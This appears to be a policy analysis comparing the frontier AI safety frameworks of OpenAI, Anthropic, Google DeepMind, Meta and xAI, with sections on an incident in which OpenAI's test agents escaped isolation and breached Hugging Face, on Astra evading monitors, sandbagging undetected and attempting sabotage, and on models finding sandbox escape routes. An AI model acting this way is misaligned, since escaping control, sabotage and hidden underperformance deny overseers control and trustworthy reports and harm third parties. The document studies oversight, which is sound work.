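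When version 2 appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but Fortune's description leaves out the conditions. The clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but does not let it drop them.

The condition about overall risk is less reassuring than it looks because it concerns only marginal risk. OpenAI could meet it most easily when its rival had behaved worst. OpenAI would still have to keep stronger safeguards than the rival, but that would require little if the rival were very careless.

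In its August and September announcements about Astra, OpenAI relied on its own safeguards and did not invoke this clause. Rivals' models could still have affected the decision, because the advisory group considers them whenever it judges safeguards. OpenAI does not have to disclose how much weight the group gives them.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been internally testing the hacking ability of the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The AI agents got out of their isolated environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their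 full abilities, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only a week later, after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.

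OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted in *The Defender's Window* that the company had also underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability.

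The lack of monitoring revived an older dispute about the framework. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model rated High for cybersecurity, and safety experts said the company had skipped the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that these applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but the requirement itself has no such condition, so the critics' reading was more natural. OpenAI could hardly use this defence for models that reportedly worked independently for days, though it could still argue that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework does not define.

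Several experts, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, went further and said that the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Johnson acknowledged some doubt, because the threshold refers to exploiting flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have involved the most serious kind. But a model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. The experts' case is stronger under this criterion, although one could still dispute how novel the attack was and how well defended the targets were.

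OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold. It promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. It later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and that Astra was its first Critical model. This implies that it did not rate the unreleased model in the incident as Critical either.

### "Cannot rule out" and the August slowdown

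Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It tightened security, began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra, including in training and testing, and paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

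The framework has no instructions for handling a model that might be Critical. But it requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and to add protections during development when OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical. OpenAI did both before giving Astra a formal rating, and it told the public within a day. It did not halt development, because work that met the new requirements could continue.

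On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour. Many other Astra projects also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, and safety research would move first.

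OpenAI had also extended its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

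Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, and noted that the framework committed the company to pausing at the Critical level. But OpenAI later said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to secure its training infrastructure. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the commitment to pause at Critical works. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some work but was not stopping.

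### The Critical rating and the release

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because that material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and built working attacks on both.

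In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The safeguards had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and account monitoring would have to stop the rest. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, initially to a small group of testers.

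OpenAI tested for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard hacking problems and planting tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. On 9 September it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model's safety, to stress that a perfect result establishes little. The test used only two planted targets, in unusual conditions. In another test, Astra tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That was a large improvement, but the failure was still common. It occurred mostly in low-stakes situations and without OpenAI's other controls.

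A more serious problem is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Monitoring was one of OpenAI's main safeguards for Astra, but when researchers instructed the model to evade it, Astra could underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed.

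The framework covers this situation, but only as a "potential response" under one of the research categories. If a High or Critical model turns out to be able to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards should hold up despite that ability. OpenAI responds that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when told to, and that in other tests it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI also describes alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. This argument is reasonable if the alignment tests can be trusted, but there is some reason to doubt them when a model can underperform without detection.

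### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

OpenAI never completely stopped developing Astra. Its two-week pause covered only some training, and after 7 August the company paused only work that did not meet its new security requirements. The large training run it held back longer was for future versions, so the hold did not delay the model it released in September.

But the halt provision may not have required a complete stop. A halt begins when a model reaches Critical and ends when OpenAI has specified suitable protections. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the day it first said that Astra might be Critical, and by the time it confirmed the rating 25 days later, it had decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. On this reading, OpenAI had met the condition for ending a halt before the duty to halt began. A company that controls both the rating and the standard for safeguards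 could always do this by finishing its safeguards before it confirms the rating. The wording would have allowed OpenAI to do less than it did after the first warning.

Not For Private Gain rejects this generous reading. It points out that OpenAI had justified leaving the Critical protections unspecified by saying it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical without updating the framework. Not For Private Gain concludes that the company improvised the protections and rewrote its rules in response to a serious incident, when it should have rewritten them beforehand.

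OpenAI had strong reasons to pause only part of its work on Astra and continue the rest under tighter controls. Researchers needed access to the model to test its alignment and safeguards, so stopping all work would have stopped safety work too. OpenAI also says that the new requirements brought great cost and delay to its research, and that models like Astra can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was better aligned than the model the company already sold. But these reasons don't explain why OpenAI had no Critical standard ready 16 months after it left a gap for one.

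The framework's text and the record suggest that OpenAI complied with the halt provision on a lenient reading, but did not do what it had led readers to expect. "Specified" need not mean "published", and "expect to update" is weaker than a promise. But outsiders could not predict what OpenAI would require for Astra or check whether it had met the requirement, because OpenAI set the standard and judged the result within a few weeks.

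It is also unclear who made that judgement. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership would have decided. In the post of 1 September, OpenAI presents the conclusion as the company's own and names no person or committee. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether the Safety and Security Committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face incident. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has dedicated staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

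### The held run and the missing framework

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold and four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. It said that new safety and security requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gave more details of how the company isolates models during training. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and they found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. OpenAI could look for such weaknesses only by letting capable models search for them, which supports its case for continuing some work. The results also show that a company should not place much confidence in a barrier it has only just built.

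OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting it. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. Such a rule would go further than version 2 of the framework, which requires safeguards during development mainly for models near or above the Critical level. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

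OpenAI did not list that framework among its safety announcements from early October to 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, summarizes the company's safeguards from training to release but does not replace the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 therefore appears to remain in force, with its Critical standard still unwritten. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity agents.

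## Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Most capability thresholds describe one dangerous skill, such as helping to build a weapon or breaking into computers. A model that does AI research could quickly help create successors with all of these skills. Anthropic's threshold covers several kinds of research, but the company concentrates on AI research because acceleration there could make every other threat on its list develop very fast. OpenAI also worries that new risks, including risks to human control of the AI system, could appear faster than it could identify them.

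The automated research threshold is therefore closer to superintelligence than any other threshold in the two companies' frameworks. It is also unusually hard to measure, because it depends partly on how fast a whole company is progressing, which no test of a single model can show. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, under a definition that dated only from July.

### Anthropic's two tests

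In principle, Anthropic's threshold covers any field in which rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now the company assesses only AI research, where it expects its models to be strongest and their effect easiest to measure. Under version 3.4 of its policy, meeting either a replacement test or an acceleration test is enough to reach the threshold.

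To meet the replacement test, Anthropic's models must be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

The acceleration test has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

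Doubling the rate of progress multiplies the yearly gain by much more than two. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold gain, twice the normal amount, would be only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

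Anthropic warns that doubling its researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. By its figures, computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

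Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves would have to work. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as labour. Under that assumption, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra very roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now have to work about ten times as fast.

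That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff have reported informally, a figure Tadepalli distrusts. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. If Anthropic had doubled that computing power on top of its normal growth, the estimated increase in labour would fall from ninefold to four-and-a-half-fold.

The acceleration test leaves out cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI, and AI brings it back to normal. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the company is moving no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the rate might stay constant instead of accelerating. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold, as long as the AI could not yet replace its whole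 research staff.

### How the definition changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. It also downgraded an older threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive independently, to a checkpoint that calls for more testing. Version 2.1, in March 2025, split the research threshold into two levels. A model reaches the lower one if it can fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it can dramatically accelerate AI progress.

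Version 3.4 has no separate entry-level threshold, so Anthropic no longer has an intermediate point at which automated research would formally require stronger safeguards. The company says only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections.

Anthropic reworded the threshold again in April 2026, describing that version's changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledging that some altered the substance. In July it added the rule about constant progress and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July rewrite took effect a week before 15 July, and METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by that date. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later under the same wording, so the rewrite did not put off the finding for long.

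Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to make "an affirmative case" that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. A lack of evidence that they had crossed it was not enough. Version 3.4 drops this requirement. Anthropic must now explain in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and it can answer no while remaining quite uncertain. This change matters most for the AI research threshold, because in February 2026 Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

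### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. High is easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, while Critical requires much greater speed.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet its High security standard |
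| Anthropic, automated research | Models that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress plausibly due to automation | Report on the risks, and delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified Critical-level protections |

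At the High level for AI research, OpenAI's only specific duty is to secure the model. Its cybersecurity rules also require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It is odd that the AI research rules don't, since a model that speeds up AI research does most of that work inside the company. The omission matters less while OpenAI's strongest models also rate High or Critical in cybersecurity, because they need those safeguards anyway.

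One published objection is that the Critical level comes too late. The critic assumes that research jumps to five times its 2024 speed and that "several months" means six, and calculates that OpenAI would make roughly three years of progress before it had to halt. Those assumptions give two and a half years. In the framework's example, a generation of models takes four weeks instead of twenty, so OpenAI could produce six generations in six months, each as large a step as the one from its o1 model to o3. If "several" meant three months, it would produce three generations and make about fifteen months of progress.

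The critic overstated that figure but also left out the progress made while research speeds up. Research is unlikely to become five times as fast overnight. If it sped up steadily over a year, it would average three times the old rate, so OpenAI would make three years of progress at the old rate before the "several months" began.

OpenAI does not have to rely on speed alone, because a superhuman research-scientist agent would also count as Critical. But the framework specifies no test for such an agent, and a company that already has one may have little time to prepare. The better safeguard is OpenAI's general duty to add protections during development when it forecasts that a model will become Critical. The objection is right about the threshold, but an early forecast could make up for much of the delay.

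The critic proposes that OpenAI halt when a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, and that an independent body decide when this has happened. Outsiders could check such a rule more easily, but testers would need many two-month tasks and would have to time people doing them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its evidence on automated research, but it still makes the final judgement. In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that automated research posed very low risk (METR 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and objected that the company had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate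 research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

By August the question was harder to settle. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems. Anthropic stated in its August Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, and it still rated the risk as low. But according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the results to be informative.

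The private version of the report was less reassuring about the factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a difference that matters because the threshold is also two.

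In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

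METR published its broader study on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

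METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

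Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models, which could be consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

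METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would easily meet the requirement that automation be a substantial cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This only partly answers Tadepalli's objection, which was about the computing power researchers have for experiments.

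It is less clear whether progress has doubled in the policy's sense. METR compared recent progress with an average over about nineteen months, whereas Anthropic must also compare it with the fastest extended period without significant help from AI. The policy's baseline is higher than METR's if progress was unusually fast during part of those months for reasons other than AI, but it may be lower if AI was already helping by then. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on these may not carry over to messier work.

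Cotra nevertheless concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. METR saw the full evidence, but acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Publishing that material would let outsiders test METR's reasoning, but might not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

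The replacement test calls for different evidence. In September Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it fully by the end of that year. Claude would then be close to meeting the replacement test, but the forecast extends a short trend, and the ratings came from models assessing the work of similar models.

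### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic announced the crossing in the documents for its planned public share offering. It filed the first, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to Zinner, who compared the successive versions, the company warned there that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward.

A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic now wrote it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had once before failed to notice such an acceleration in time.

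METR published its findings three days after that. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold but called this view "uncertain", though it did not think the model was close to replacing all of its researchers. The next day, Anthropic filed the second amendment, which declared that the threshold had been met, based on the company's overall progress and the models it expected. Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

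The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. This is sensible because by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for the scores will prepare too late.

A forecast is harder to check than a measurement. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions, and the filing does not include the size of the acceleration Anthropic expects. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later, so a reader who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the news.

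### What the determination requires

The determination alone does not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, improve its security, or seek board approval. The policy's strongest remaining duties apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold. That label fits the replacement test well, but the acceleration test measures a whole company's progress. A finding about expected models also leaves it unclear which model, if any, has the label now.

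The mandatory external review and the duties to delay both depend on that label, and the delays also depend on what competitors have. Anthropic did more than the determination alone required when it paused the general release of new advanced models in late November.

Alongside this threshold, the policy describes Anthropic's plans for ambitious research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers and for systematic assessments of its models' alignment. Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". Logging addresses a danger that Anthropic described to investors: as Claude does more of its work, the company may lose sight of processes that then become difficult for any person to understand or control.

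Anthropic writes "we will" before each of these plans but explains in a footnote that the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Its concrete plans for security and alignment remain goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and meeting the threshold does not turn them into firm deadlines.

Karnofsky had argued that the old promise to pause gave Anthropic an incentive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold. The November determination fits his argument, since Anthropic declared the threshold met early, based on a forecast, once doing so no longer meant an automatic pause. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, so the episode is weak evidence that the new policy makes Anthropic more candid.

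Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither malicious insiders nor attackers backed by the most powerful states could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Stopping insiders would probably require controls that even the chief executive could not get around. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind these arguments, so Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether their models have manipulated the evidence.

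## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers

In some circumstances Anthropic must delay a model if all its close competitors have strong protections, and OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. Other developers' promises therefore affect what these two companies have to do. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all revised their frameworks between April and June 2026. At the highest level of risk, each may continue developing a model if it judges its protections good enough. They differ most in how much they reveal about how they would make that judgement.

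### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, on 17 April. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities the model would need.

Three of the five levels concern misuse. They cover models that could help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, models that give comparable help with cyberattacks, and models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google describes the last of these, the manipulation level, as exploratory.

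The other two levels concern AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of acceleration, but Google removed it in version 3.0. Only Google can determine what "substantially" means, so others can't dispute whether a model meets the threshold in the way METR and Anthropic could argue about whether an acceleration of 1.97 was close enough to two.

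Version 3.1 also introduced two lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons and the other covers misalignment.

### Early-warning tests

Google assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, although it may skip this for small releases to trusted testers. It runs "early warning evaluations", which test the model on specific threats. Testers give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, so that the results reflect what other people could build with it. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, and the gap should be wide enough that no model crosses the critical level before the next assessment. For later versions of the same model, Google repeats the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier reasons for considering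 it safe.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Changing a threshold after a model has reached it is reasonable if the test was too sensitive, but the framework does not require Google to tell anyone about the change.

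For the two AI research levels, Google can also rely on records of its own progress, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than it does into using its models for AI research. With weapons or hacking, however, an outsider might work harder than Google's testers to draw out a model's abilities.

Google requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level. At the AI research levels, it also requires one before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research. It does not require a safety case for further development at any level. Google could therefore keep training a model that had reached all five levels while still working on safeguards against misuse and misalignment, as long as it considered its security adequate.

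### How Google handles misalignment

A model reaches the misalignment level when Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control, given how well it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight. Google then periodically assesses the danger, including from internal use. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It may also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that would make its abilities dangerous. This is hard to judge because a model that can evade oversight may also be able to hide its tendencies from testers.

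It is also odd that Google treats this as one of the lower, tracked levels. In its framework, misalignment can become a severe risk only when a model also accelerates or automates AI research. Such a model would have unusually good opportunities for sabotage, which is a reason for stricter requirements at that point. But a model that can escape oversight could also do severe harm while building security infrastructure, which Google lists as a high-risk internal use. Version 3.1 has no higher misalignment level. Version 3.0 had one, and Google said it was still researching how to deal with models that reached it.

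### Google's recommendations and its comparisons with rivals

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical level, using RAND's scale. For the misuse levels it recommends "Security Level 2+", which it added to the scale. This level should protect the weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends Level 3 for the acceleration level and Level 4 for the automation level. Google DeepMind addresses these recommendations to the whole field and believes they will work only if every frontier developer follows them.

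Google can go ahead without the recommended security if it judges its existing security adequate. One acceptable reason is that its security matches what other companies apply to similar models. Another is that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

Rivals' models also affect decisions about safeguards against misuse. Google measures its misuse levels against a world without generative AI, so a rival's model cannot keep a Google model below a threshold. But once a Google model has crossed a threshold, Google may treat a similar public model with weaker safeguards as a sign that its own release adds little risk. Google could use this argument without telling the public, whereas OpenAI must publicly announce when it relies on its comparable clause.

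It is unclear who at Google would decide. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, but version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph governance section, in which Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities but does not say to whom. A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall, but calls this section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to the public that Google has not dealt with, Google only "aims" to inform the authorities.

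### Meta's numerical thresholds

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 7 April 2026 and replaces a policy from February 2025. Meta announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a safety report on its model Muse Spark. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta rates each model as Critical, High, or "moderate or lower" before adding safeguards.

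Meta changed its instruction for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because Meta still says it will continue developing a Critical model only after putting safeguards in place and confirming that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This amounts to a pause until the safeguards work. However, a table in the same document sets a looser condition, that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta does not explain which wording takes priority.

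Meta's security rules are harder to defend. Meta acknowledges that a Critical model may need such tight access restrictions that active development could not continue. Yet it promises to protect the weights of Critical models only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It does not qualify its promise for High models, which are less dangerous, in this way.

Meta has also made its thresholds easier to reach. Under the old policy, a model generally had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could have argued that a model was below the threshold because a rival's model offered the same help. Meta now rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. For most cyber scenarios, it also compares the model with a world without frontier AI. Meta is less strict in how it defines experiments that measure a model's help. The control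 group may use existing AI models, so the measured effect of Meta's model would shrink as rivals' models improve.

Of the three companies, Meta gives the most numbers. In cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category needs no further testing. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not deploy it before running harder tests. The High rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network in one of ten attempts without setting off an alarm.

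Meta gives an example target for its biological weapons safeguards. On a test called BioTIER, the model should refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests that use these tricks and still pass. Meta may raise these figures for more capable models, but 40% is hard to reconcile with its promise not to release a High model without strong evidence that the safeguards resist attack.

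Tests for loss of control become more demanding once a model can consistently complete programming tasks that take a professional at least two hours. Meta also proposes to judge that AI progress has accelerated if models master at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of each benchmark's publication. The measure is crude because some benchmarks are easier than others, but outsiders could check it without access to Meta's records.

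Meta has released the weights of some of its models, so its framework covers open releases in more detail than Google's. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Before an open release, Meta trains the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. It also tests the safeguards on the assumption that attackers can retrain the model. A model could be safe enough for Meta's own apps but fail these tests.

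The Chief AI Officer approves releases, with support from the Director of Alignment and Risk. The board oversees compliance in general, but the framework does not require board approval for any model.

### How xAI removed its numerical limits

xAI, which makes the Grok models and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, has moved away from numbers. In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) contained placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical knowledge about viruses. By December, xAI (2025) had two actual limits. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June contains neither limit.

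The loss of the MASK limit matters little. When xAI first adopted it, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and a model could have passed while lying almost half the time. The biology and chemistry limit was more useful. Outsiders could not run xAI's internal test but could have asked the company for its score.

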